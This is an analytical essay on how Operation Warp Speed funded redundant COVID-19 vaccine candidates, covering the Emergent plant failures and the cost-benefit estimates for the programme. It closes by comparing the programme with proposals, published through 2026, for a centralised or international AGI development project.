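AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide on 6 September 2020, after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. The American trial had opened a week earlier. British regulators let injections resume within days, but the American trial did not restart until 23 October.

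In November 2020 AstraZeneca announced an average efficacy of 70% from its British and Brazilian trials. The average combined 62% efficacy in people who received two full doses with 90% in a smaller group who received a half dose first because of an error in measuring the vaccine's strength. The discrepancy made the American trial more important. Its first results came on 22 March 2021, and the trial's monitoring board disputed them within a day. If the trial had not been paused, they might have arrived in early February, before the FDA authorised Janssen's vaccine.

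At the end of March 2021, AstraZeneca still had not applied for an EUA, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The government had by then ordered 600 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna, enough for 300 million people. It had increased its AstraZeneca order to 300 million doses in October 2020, so it had planned to use the vaccine. The FDA never rejected the vaccine. In November 2022, AstraZeneca's chief executive said the company would withdraw its American application because demand was low (Slater, *Sanofi, GSK Secure European COVID-19 Booster Approval, AstraZeneca Withdraws U.S. Application*, 2022).

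Janssen's vaccine reached the American public, but regulators gradually restricted it. On 13 April 2021, about six weeks after authorisation, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause while they investigated six cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. In December 2021 the CDC advised people to choose an mRNA vaccine if they could. In May 2022 the FDA limited Janssen's vaccine to adults who could not have another COVID-19 vaccine or would otherwise refuse vaccination. By then the agency had confirmed 60 cases of the clotting disorder, about three per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. The last American doses expired in May 2023, and the FDA revoked the authorisation on 1 June at Janssen's request.

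Janssen's vaccine was clearly better than no vaccine. In its trial, the vaccine group had 46 fewer severe cases of COVID-19 than the placebo group, with about 22,000 people in each group. That is roughly 2,000 severe cases prevented per million people vaccinated, within a few months. The clotting risk of three cases per million was small by comparison, even allowing for how dangerous the clots were. But regulators could restrict the vaccine because the programme had also produced mRNA vaccines, which offered at least as much protection without that risk.

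AstraZeneca's vaccine caused the same disorder in other countries. This was a shared failure at the level of the platform.

### One plant for both vector vaccines

The two vector vaccines also shared a factory, Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore. On 24 May 2020 the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to keep the plant ready for this work. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes what followed. Democrats led the investigation of this Trump administration contract, but most of the evidence comes from Emergent's emails and from its two customers.

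In April 2020 BARDA found substantial evidence that Emergent's plant did not follow good manufacturing practice, the minimum rules for cleanliness, training and record-keeping. FDA inspectors found that employees lacked training and that work areas were not separated well enough to prevent contamination. The administration still recommended Emergent to both vaccine companies. Kadlec later told investigators he had not known about these findings before the award, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions…* (2022).

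Emergent's managers also knew about the plant's faults. In June 2020 a colleague asked Sean Kirk, the head of manufacturing, whether the quality group had room to improve, and he called this "a huge understatement". A month later he assured AstraZeneca that the plant had the systems and staff it needed. Emergent signed agreements worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca, and began commercial production in late July without correcting all the faults.

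In October and November, microbes spoiled seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine. AstraZeneca sent specialists, who concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In December, microbes and faulty equipment led to the loss of about 30 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. According to an outside consultant, employees removed warning tags from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, and put the tags back that evening.

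Then AstraZeneca's virus contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Johnson & Johnson found an abnormal test result in the batch, which was from February, on 5 March 2021, and further tests detected the virus. Emergent's staff had not decontaminated properly or disposed of waste safely. The adenoviruses in these vaccines can't reproduce in people, but manufacturers grow them in cells that supply the gene they lack, so a small amount of one virus could multiply in a batch of the other. Emergent informed AstraZeneca and the health department on 26 March, three weeks after the first abnormal result.

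The government permanently stopped AstraZeneca production at Bayview on 11 April. Five days later it paused production of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine there and began withholding payments. The plant restarted in August, making only Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. In early 2022, regulators from the European Union, Canada and South Africa found that it still did not meet their standards. None of the 15 batches it made after restarting was usable.

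The table shows what became of the plant's output, using the committees' figures.

| Outcome | Johnson & Johnson, million doses | AstraZeneca, million doses |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to quality failures before the April 2021 pause | 195 | 46 |
| Expired while in quarantine | – | 60 |
| Released by the FDA after testing | 165 | 15 |
| Lost after production restarted | 225 | – |
| Total | 585 | 121 |

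About 180 million of 706 million doses, roughly a quarter, were fit for release, and about 525 million were lost. Earlier public figures were much lower. In May 2021 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021) mentioned up to 15 million spoiled Johnson & Johnson doses. Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known* put the losses disclosed before the 2022 investigation at 85 million.

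KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* noted that Emergent called the committees' estimate, then nearly 400 million doses, inaccurate. The figures can mislead because they convert bulk material into doses and include batches that Emergent abandoned partway through. Most of the lost "doses" were never in vials. Some losses are normal in vaccine production, although Johnson & Johnson told investigators that Emergent's rejection rate was higher than usual.

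When the government terminated Emergent's contract in November 2021, it had paid the company $330 million, and it avoided paying another $320 million. It did not ask for its money back, partly because the FDA had released some of the vaccine. Officials also chose to end the contract by agreement, to avoid a long legal dispute over whether Emergent had broken it. Marks told the investigators that the FDA had wrongly assumed an experienced manufacturer could make the vaccines well.

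### How separate vaccines came to share a failure

Suppose that two vaccines have both succeeded in their trials, and that any plant has a 70% chance of producing usable vaccine on time. If each vaccine has its own plant, the chance that at least one reaches the public is

1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91.

If two vaccines share a plant, the risk of losing both rises from 9% to 30%. This calculation understates the problem at Bayview, because sharing also made the plant more likely to fail: one company's adenovirus could contaminate the other's vaccine.

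Vaccines on the same platform need similar equipment and skills, so their developers tend to want the same contractors. The programme had chosen candidates in pairs so that each could replace the other, but paired companies were also the most likely to share a factory. Using different platforms did protect the mRNA supply from the contamination in Baltimore, because Pfizer made its own bulk vaccine and Moderna used another contractor, Lonza.

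A second supplier would also have helped. Janssen's first American doses used bulk vaccine from a plant in the Netherlands, so vaccinations could continue. AstraZeneca had no other bulk supplier for the American market. Merck's plant was not yet ready to help Janssen in March 2021.

### Who ended each candidate, and what the public received

The table gives the government's initial commitments, which sometimes differ from what it finally paid. It counts only American doses given outside trials by May 2023, when the federal public health emergency ended.

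| Candidate | Initial government commitment | Who ended or restricted it in the US | American doses given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanofi/GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | The companies, which came too late for the American market | None |
| Merck, Ebola-type vector | About $27 million, outside the programme | Merck, after weak phase 1 results | None |
| Merck, measles vector | None | Merck, after weak phase 1 results | None |
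| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion for trials and 100 million doses | AstraZeneca, citing low demand | None |
| Janssen | $456 million for development, then $1 billion for 100 million doses | The FDA restricted it, and Janssen later asked for revocation | About 19 million |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion for 100 million doses | Nobody, but manufacturing problems delayed it until mRNA vaccines had met most of the demand | Fewer than 100,000 |

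Merck's two candidates were the only ones dropped promptly after bad results, and they were not in the programme. Within the portfolio, the government adjusted mainly by buying more of the vaccines that worked, adding 200 million doses to each of its initial orders from Pfizer and Moderna. It also kept its agreements with slower companies, which was sensible in early 2021 because a sudden safety problem with the mRNA vaccines would have made every alternative valuable. It did terminate its contract with Emergent, but that was for a factory rather than a vaccine candidate.

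In March 2021 the United States lent about 4 million AstraZeneca doses to Mexico and Canada, and in April it promised to share up to 60 million with other countries. The FDA later cleared about 15 million of the AstraZeneca doses made in Baltimore, partly so that the government could donate them. Another 60 million expired before they could be released, and the government agreed to reimburse AstraZeneca $176,000 for destroying them. About 12 million of the roughly 31 million Janssen doses delivered within the United States went unused.

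In early 2021 the government had 1.2 billion doses on order, half of them from the four companies that did not use mRNA. By May 2023 Americans had received about 676 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Janssen supplied just under 3% of them but accounted for around 7% of vaccinated people, because one injection was a full course. Novavax supplied about one dose in 7,500, and Pfizer and Moderna supplied nearly all the rest.

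## 2021 to 2026: what the redundancy cost and gained, and what later programmes kept

Four of the six companies together supplied only about 3% of American doses. Whether the government wasted its money on them depends on how much it spent and on what it would have lost if Pfizer and Moderna had failed too.

### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the programme's vaccine spending range from $10 billion to $29 billion, mainly because they come from different dates and count different things. Many count obligations, which are legal commitments to pay that the government takes on when it signs a contract. The government may pay the money much later or not at all.

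HHS announced the earliest figure in the table when the programme began. The others come from GAO's *The Funding*, the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021), *How New Models of Vaccine Development for COVID-19*, and a later report from the Congressional Research Service.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Almost $10 billion | May 2020 | Money Congress had directed to the whole effort, including treatments |
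| At least $10 billion | 15 October 2020 | Obligations under the awards for the six vaccines |
| At least $18 billion | 15 October 2020 | Estimated full value of those same awards |
| $18 billion | Around the end of 2020 | Reported budget of the whole programme, including $6 billion moved from the national stockpile and $1 billion from the CDC |
| About $13 billion | 31 December 2020 | Obligations to the six companies for development, manufacturing and doses |
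| At least $20 billion | 14 March 2021 | Obligations for vaccines, including extra doses, tracking and distribution |
| About $29 billion | February 2022 | Commitments to seven manufacturers, inside and outside the programme |

The $13 billion is the best measure of what the government risked, because it committed most of that money before any trial had produced results. By March 2021 the total also included extra doses of vaccines already known to work. Athey and colleagues write that the programme "spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates", but in 2020 that figure was closer to the value of the contracts than to the amount paid.

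Actual payments were far smaller. By 31 October 2020, nine days before Pfizer announced its result, the health department had obligated $13.3 billion for vaccines and paid out $1.28 billion. These figures also cover work outside Operation Warp Speed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), BARDA had by then allocated $9.6 billion to vaccines within the programme and $5.7 billion to vaccines outside it. If every trial had failed that week, the government would have had to pay well over $1.28 billion in total, because the companies had already done work they had not yet billed.

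### The cost of the vaccines that Americans hardly used

Roughly $6.7 billion went to the less successful candidates, an estimate based mainly on the government's initial commitments. It promised up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi, $1.6 billion to Novavax and $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, or $4.9 billion in all, for vaccines that Americans received in tiny numbers or not at all. The rest consists of almost $1.5 billion from Janssen's two awards and $330 million paid to Emergent for its Baltimore plant.

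Between $5 billion and $7 billion, or roughly 40% to 50% of the $13 billion, went to candidates that supplied few or no American doses. The range is approximate because final payments differed from initial commitments. It also assigns no value to Janssen's 19 million American doses or to the doses that other countries received.

*How New Models of Vaccine Development for COVID-19* compares this kind of spending to insurance, which can be a prudent purchase even if the buyer never makes a claim. The comparison holds only if the premium was reasonable for the risk, and that depends on what an early vaccine was worth.

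### What the early doses were worth

In February 2021, Ahuja and colleagues compared three cases to estimate what the United States gained by building vaccine capacity before trials finished.

| Capacity built before approval | Courses a year | Benefit compared with none | 70% of Americans vaccinated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | October 2021 |
| Actual | 450 million | $389.9 billion | July 2021 |
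| Recommended by their model | 1.05 billion | $556.9 billion | March 2021 |

The dates come from dividing about 230 million people, or 70 per cent of the population, by the number of vaccine courses supplied each month. At the actual capacity of 37.5 million courses a month, vaccination takes about six months, so a 1 January start leads to a July finish. Without early investment, vaccination at the same capacity starts on 1 April and ends in October. At the recommended capacity of 87.5 million courses a month, it takes less than three months.

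The actual investment brought vaccination forward by three months, each worth $130 billion, or about $4.3 billion a day. On that estimate, less than two days of earlier vaccination would cover the $5 billion to $7 billion for the less successful candidates, and less than five days would cover the whole $20 billion.

Several assumptions behind the $390 billion make it too low:

- Ahuja and colleagues assumed that companies could have built their factories within three months of approval, which they call a very ambitious timetable. A longer delay would have cost more.
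- They assumed that treatments, distancing and other measures would remove half the pandemic's harm by the time a vaccine arrived. They later judged this too optimistic, since infections were at a record high in December 2020.
- They spread 200,000 deaths a month across the world by population, which gives the United States about 8,700. The real American toll was 545,000 by late March 2021, or more than 40,000 a month.

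The estimate is also too high because the model assumes that all the harm stops once 70% of people are vaccinated. Glennerster, Che and colleagues note in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that the vaccines did not protect against transmission as durably as officials had hoped, and that health officials gave up on herd immunity.

This matters because most of the $390 billion is economic output. In the model, an American life is worth $7 million and each death takes away 10 of 71 years, so a death counts for a little under $1 million. At 8,700 deaths a month, that comes to less than $9 billion of the $130 billion. The rest depends on how quickly vaccination lets businesses reopen, which is much harder to measure than deaths. But even if the true benefit was only a tenth of the estimate, early capacity was still worth $39 billion, about twice what the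 government had obligated by March 2021.

Vaccine supply was ahead of the model's projection. In April 2021, federal officials told GAO that they expected to have enough doses for every adult by the end of May.

### Later estimates

Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths worldwide in their first year. Valuing each life at $1.3 million, a global average, they put the benefit from reduced mortality alone at over $18 trillion. This is broader than the value of redundancy, because it compares having vaccines with having none. It also includes many vaccines that the United States never paid for, so only some unknown share of the benefit is due to Operation Warp Speed.

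Athey and colleagues estimate that the capacity companies built early was worth $18.8 trillion to the world, and would have been worth $15.8 trillion if it had come three months later. Having it three months sooner was therefore worth $3 trillion. Ahuja and colleagues put the worldwide value of the same three-month gain at $1.6 trillion, so estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

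These estimates also come from overlapping groups of economists who had urged governments in 2020 to spend more, so their agreement that early capacity was well worth the money is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. But that conclusion follows mostly from the cost of the pandemic, which is less open to dispute.

### Would two vaccines have been enough?

As things turned out, Pfizer and Moderna could have supplied the country alone, and the other four candidates added little but cost. Janssen's vaccine helped in the spring of 2021, when doses were scarce, but without it the mRNA companies would have made up the difference within weeks.

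Nobody could know this in August 2020. Under the probabilities Ahuja and colleagues used that month, Pfizer and Moderna together had about a 32% chance of producing at least one successful vaccine. Adding the other four candidates, at their stages of development at the time, raised the chance to about 63%. If success was worth $390 billion, the extra 31 percentage points were worth about $120 billion.

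The results suggest that the economists were too pessimistic about mRNA, but funding the other candidates made sense even with very little doubt about it. At a cost of $7 billion and a benefit of $390 billion, those candidates had to raise the chance of success by less than two percentage points to pay for themselves. To justify dropping them, a planner would have had to be about 98% sure that the mRNA vaccines would succeed, when no regulator had ever licensed one.

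Events elsewhere support this. CureVac's mRNA vaccine was only 47% effective. Australia had agreed to pay $1 billion for 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine. Its developers abandoned it after early trials because recipients produced antibodies that caused false positives on HIV tests, a problem few planners would have expected.

The objection applies more strongly to money the government committed later. By the spring of 2021, it knew that both mRNA vaccines worked and had ordered enough of them for 300 million people. From then on, each month of support for a slower candidate provided much less insurance.

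### Pfizer and the guaranteed buyer

Pfizer took no federal money for development, yet its vaccine was the first the FDA authorised. According to BioCentury, the company did not consider itself part of Operation Warp Speed. Some critics conclude that the programme was unnecessary.

Slaoui replied that the government's promise to buy the vaccine gave Pfizer a reason to take the risk. He told BioCentury that this incentive made up 90% of the help Pfizer received, and that the rest was support with procurement and distribution. The contract was valuable because it protected Pfizer from a collapse in demand like those after SARS and Zika.

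Slaoui probably overstates the effect. BioNTech had been working on the vaccine since January, and Pfizer signed the contract only six days before its large trial began. Ahuja and colleagues think the prices in such contracts were close to the average production cost, so the deals probably reduced firms' uncertainty more than they raised the profit from investing. Pfizer could also expect to sell to many other governments. It would very likely have developed the vaccine without the American order, though Americans might have received fewer of the early doses.

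But Pfizer's success doesn't show what the other companies could have done. Moderna depended on outside money to pay for its trials and manufacturing. Pfizer itself delivered only about half of the 40 million doses it had forecast for 2020, and later argued that earlier investment in its supply chain would have let it expand faster. A programme that relied only on purchase guarantees would have had fewer companies, and those that remained might have produced fewer doses.

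### The credit due to earlier research

Many scientists give most of the credit to work done before the pandemic. Vega Villar's *Inside the Quest for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports a talk in which Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease institute, traced the vaccines back to a 1996 conversation with President Clinton about HIV. That conversation led to a federal Vaccine Research Center, where Peter Kwong worked out the structure of an HIV surface protein. Researchers adapted his methods to other viruses, which helped them choose the stabilised spike.

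This is a good argument about who deserves praise, but it does not reduce the estimated value of early capacity. Ahuja and colleagues compare cases with the same vaccines and the same earlier research, changing only the date and size of the factories. The value of that research is the much larger benefit of having a vaccine in 2021 rather than years later.

The argument limits what other governments can learn from the programme, because a government that copied its contracts for a disease with no promising vaccine design could spend just as much and get no vaccine.

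### Too few candidates, or too little capacity?

Athey and colleagues criticise the programme for doing too little, spending $18 billion on six candidates when their group recommended 27 at over three times the cost. Glennerster and colleagues report an early estimate that a funder needed at least 15 candidates for an 80% chance of one success.

Clinics could run only a limited number of large trials at once. Glennerster and colleagues also cite Paul Mango, a health official who worked on the programme, as saying that its staff could not have managed many more candidates.

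Judging by the economists' own figures, the shortage of factories seems to have been more serious than any shortage of candidates. In their comparison, the recommended investment was worth $167 billion more than the actual one. Both cases include the same three vaccines, from Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, and the gain comes from giving each a larger capacity. The full portfolio behind the recommendation has 18 candidates and costs $223 per person, or about $73 billion. (The version with 27 candidates assumes cheaper capacity and costs about $55 billion.) Even at $73 billion, the extra spending would have returned roughly three times its cost if companies could have more than doubled their output by January 2021. That is doubtful, given the shortages of materials and trained staff.

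### The neglect of delivery

Critics of the vaccination campaign have the strongest case. States had little money to prepare for it. Congress voted another $8.75 billion only in late December 2020, after vaccination had begun, and the first $3 billion for the states was due by 19 January, five weeks after the first injections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines*, the CDC eventually received $16.25 billion for vaccination programmes in that financial year.

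In January 2021 Slaoui admitted that the number of injections was only a third to a half of what the programme had planned. Officials had shipped doses to places that states chose from a list of 70,000 addresses. They assumed that a hospital asking for 900 doses had a plan to vaccinate 900 people, but often it didn't. Slaoui still thought states should make these decisions, but said the programme should perhaps have given them more support.

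If poor preparation delayed the whole campaign by a week, it cost about $30 billion, at an estimated $4.3 billion a day. Spending a few billion dollars on clinics and staff in the autumn would have been cheap by comparison. Failing to do so was a serious mistake, but it had little to do with redundancy, because a programme with a single successful vaccine would have needed the same clinics.

### Seven conditions that made redundancy affordable and fast

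Seven conditions appear to have contributed to the programme's success. One success can't prove that all seven were necessary, but comparing the programme with efforts that lacked one or another of them shows what difference the missing condition made.

1. **Mature prior research.** Developers began with a well-understood target and with platforms that could turn a genetic sequence into a vaccine within weeks. HIV researchers have had decades of funding and several platforms, but no design that works. Six HIV vaccines tested side by side would probably have given six failures.

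2. **Delay cost far more than duplication.** The less successful candidates cost $5 billion to $7 billion, while each day of delay cost about $4.3 billion. For most vaccines a delay costs much less.

3. **Separate firms brought their own staff and plants.** By early September 2020, developers around the world had 321 COVID-19 vaccines under way, 33 of them in human trials. The government could choose among working teams and did not have to create any. Pfizer used its own factories. Where companies had to share a contractor, as at Emergent's plant, their vaccines were much less separate than they appeared.

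4. **One payer with emergency powers guaranteed demand.** Congress had made up to about $30 billion available through one emergency account, for vaccines among other things, and officials could put vaccine makers first in the queue for supplies. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, had no such backing. Glennerster and colleagues explain that it could sign contracts only for money it already held, so most of its orders came after those of rich countries.

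5. **A clear, quick test, judged by an independent regulator.** A phase 3 trial could show within months whether a vaccine prevented disease, and the FDA had published the minimum result it would accept. COVID-19 treatments had the same regulator but nothing like the same trials. Slaoui told BioCentury that researchers ran more than 400, most of them without a control group, and could not draw conclusions from them.

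6. **Failures were partly independent.** Sanofi's vaccine had too low a dose, the adenovirus vaccines caused rare clots, and Queensland's interfered with HIV tests. None of these problems affected the mRNA vaccines. The independence was only partial, because all six of the programme's candidates used the spike protein.

7. **A failed candidate could be discarded at bounded loss.** Merck stopped its vaccines after small trials, and the government's contracts limited what it owed if it ended them. A vaccine that nobody injects does no harm, and regulators could still restrict Janssen's after millions of people had received it.

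The evidence is strongest on the cost of delay, which by estimate far exceeded the cost of funding extra candidates. It is weakest on whether the platforms would fail independently of one another, because only a few candidates failed, and some of those failures had more to do with manufacturing or timing than with the platform.

The conditions also depend on one another. Serious harm from delay justifies paying for several candidates, but this helps only if a test can identify the good ones in time. Having candidates whose failures are independent helps only if the funder can drop a bad one without losing the rest.

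### What later programmes kept

In April 2023 the Biden administration launched Project NextGen, a $5 billion successor to Operation Warp Speed. It aimed to develop COVID-19 vaccines that would protect for longer, cover more variants and do more to block infection. Like its predecessor, it backed several technologies at once, including vaccines taken as a nasal spray or a pill. The case for speed was much weaker, since working vaccines were already plentiful.

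Germany kept a different part of the model, standby manufacturing capacity. In 2022 it contracted five manufacturers to maintain production lines that they could switch to a pandemic vaccine, Glennerster and colleagues report. Slaoui had warned BioCentury that a factory left idle until the next pandemic is useless, because it has no trained staff or approved process. He wanted a permanent network of plants that would keep making vaccines against likely threats. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that enough spare capacity for the whole world would cost $60 billion to build and $5 billion a year to maintain, and would avert $539 billion in losses.

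American policy changed direction in 2025. On 1 May, HHS and NIH announced Generation Gold Standard, a platform for vaccines made from chemically inactivated whole viruses. Its funding was $500 million, according to news reports, and its first targets were influenza and coronaviruses. Slaoui had rejected this type of vaccine in 2020. The same month, HHS cancelled a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

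On 5 August 2025, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, and turned down or cancelled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. A few projects in their final stages could continue, but BARDA would start no new ones. The decision did not affect the department's other uses of mRNA.

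Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move the money to safer and broader platforms that would keep working as viruses mutate. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) noted that the decision followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists, and that President Trump had once called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle".

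Scientists told Science News that the government's claims about safety and efficacy were incorrect (*mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*). Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, called the decision a dangerous reversal that put millions of lives at risk. BioPharm International (2025) reported that Jerome Adams, the surgeon general in Trump's first term, predicted that it would "cost lives".

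The trial results give Kennedy's argument only limited support. Protection from Pfizer's vaccine declined within months, and mutations weakened the vaccines. But the vulnerability to mutations comes more from targeting the spike protein than from using mRNA, since Novavax's protein vaccine also did much worse against the Beta variant. A whole-virus vaccine might give broader protection because it exposes the immune system to other viral proteins too. Only a large trial could establish that, whereas the mRNA vaccines had already succeeded in several large trials.

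The decision is also hard to defend as a choice of portfolio. Adding whole-virus vaccines, which Operation Warp Speed lacked, would have spread the risk more widely, but BARDA also closed off new work on mRNA, the platform that had produced a vaccine fastest. If the next pandemic virus is hard to grow safely in bulk, whole-virus vaccines will be slow to make, and the government will have done less to prepare the quickest alternative.

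By late 2026, mRNA had regained some ground with regulators. The FDA had declined to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine earlier in the year, but its advisers unanimously supported it in June (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*), and the agency had approved it by mid-August. Pecci (2026) warned in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* that public scepticism about mRNA could still limit sales. The approval shows that companies can bring mRNA vaccines to market without BARDA when they expect regular customers, as they do for flu vaccines, which sell every year. A vaccine against a virus that may never spread has almost no buyers except governments.

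BARDA still pays for rival approaches, though on a much smaller scale and for other products. In August 2026 it raised the budget of a competition for antiviral drugs to $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). Nine teams each received $2.5 million for early work on drugs against virus families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya. In the next stage, they and other competitors can win up to $52.5 million for reaching milestones. This staged competition is close to Nelson's original advice to choose between rival projects while they are still cheap.

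## 2023 to 2026: proposals for a single AGI project, and the cost of parallel approaches inside it

Most proposals to put AGI development under one authority take the Manhattan Project as their model. An early example is *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. It proposes that the government compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under federal officials. The companies could continue their ordinary commercial work, but they could carry out the riskiest training runs, the long computations that produce new models, only in secure government data centres disconnected from outside networks. The government would also spend several billion dollars training models that no company had a commercial reason to build, so that researchers could study dangerous behaviour early.

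Later proposals put more weight on winning a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses a national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The project would assess how well people could control its systems before deciding which capabilities to develop. It would also have to move quickly, because China had announced about $250 billion in infrastructure investments.

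Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralised US project to develop AGI could be made safer, but takes no position on whether the country should have one. Her design has a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse new training runs, and checkpoints where staff must show that it is safe to continue. It also has a separate team for each line of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

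Others expect or want the government to take over. *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no startup could handle superintelligence. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology to oligarchs.

By early December 2026 the US government had not committed to any of these plans. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) reports that President Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to recommend the federal government's role. RAND, where Nelson had made his case for parallel research in 1959, advised the government to spend money now on keeping its options open, because the best course was unclear (summarised in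 *Import AI 473*, Clark, 2026).

### International proposals

The usual models for an international project are the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests Intelsat as another, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. Governments founded Intelsat in the 1960s to build and own a global system of communications satellites.

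Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty. The United States and eight allies would found the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. The author calls the note work in progress and supports such a project only tentatively.

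Some international plans would keep AI companies separate. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* would leave development to one or more corporations with shareholders in many countries, under a government's rules. Under Plan A, which the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China would agree to move almost all AI chips into data centres that the other could inspect, and to raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together. Existing companies would still train the models, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. A government that mainly wants to control the pace of development may therefore not need to merge the developers.

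### Three meanings of "a Warp Speed for AI"

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, uses the vaccine programme as his model. He wants the government to set a target and tests for reaching it, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups, coordinate computing power, and protect the developers from espionage. The target is an AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one.

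The name can refer to three different policies:

- **Public money for private firms.** The government pays companies or helps them with supplies, and they keep control of their products.
- **One central project.** A single authority directs the work and may replace the separate developers.
- **Several approaches in parallel.** A funder backs different technical methods at the same time because it doesn't know which will work.

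Operation Warp Speed used public money to fund several vaccine approaches in parallel, with a central command for funding and logistics, but it never merged the companies. A government could adopt public funding, central command or parallel approaches without the other two, and only parallel approaches provide redundancy.

Laye's plan is mostly the first policy, with a little of the third. He rejects a new Manhattan Project as infeasible, citing a workshop of six forecasters and five policy experts who doubted that the government could manage AI development directly. He is certain that his plan would reach its target within a year. The vaccine record hardly supports this, because the companies that succeeded in a year had a long head start.

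The third policy is often called a Manhattan Project. An opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal calls for a Manhattan Project-style initiative but describes a portfolio of neglected alignment ideas that researchers would pursue simultaneously. Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy is less misleading here than it sounds, because the original project also built plants for rival methods.

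### The case for and against one Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), presented as a rough research note, is the fullest comparison of one project with several. According to the note, it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but the best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power.

The main argument for a single project is that competing companies have a reason to neglect safety to release products first. Merging them would remove that pressure, and pooling their computing power could also give the United States a larger lead over China. The project could then slow down when its systems became dangerous without falling behind. A single project might also make it easier to protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft.

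Forethought objects to each of these. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also pushes companies to inspect each other's systems and publish safety research. China would have more reason to steal the weights, and it might respond by centralising its own work, which would shrink the lead again. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer developers could mean less innovation. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

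The argument about power was decisive for the authors. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct or sell a comparable service, and it would be closely tied to the US government. Rules could be set to limit its power, but the authors doubted that anything would enforce them once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. The 2026 treaty is meant to address this objection by giving several countries a veto over major decisions and splitting the encrypted weights between the founders so that none could use them alone. The United States would still host half the data centres, so much would depend on whether the encryption and shared kill switches worked.

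Forethought treats lost innovation mainly as something that might slow the project. That loss could also leave the project dependent on a method that later fails, a risk that a portfolio reduces. But a portfolio needs teams that each have a real chance of having their method chosen, and that chance gives them a reason to hurry and hide problems. A manager who ends the rivalry by choosing the winner in advance also removes the redundancy. The vaccine companies raced too, but an outside regulator decided whether each vaccine was good enough.

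### What would correspond to a platform, a candidate and a dose

The vaccine terms have rough equivalents in AI.

| Vaccine programme | Consolidated AGI effort | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A training method or a safety design | One model can combine several safety designs |
| Candidate | A trained model | Developers can use one model to help build the next |
| Dose | Capacity to run the model for users | The same chips can run many different models |

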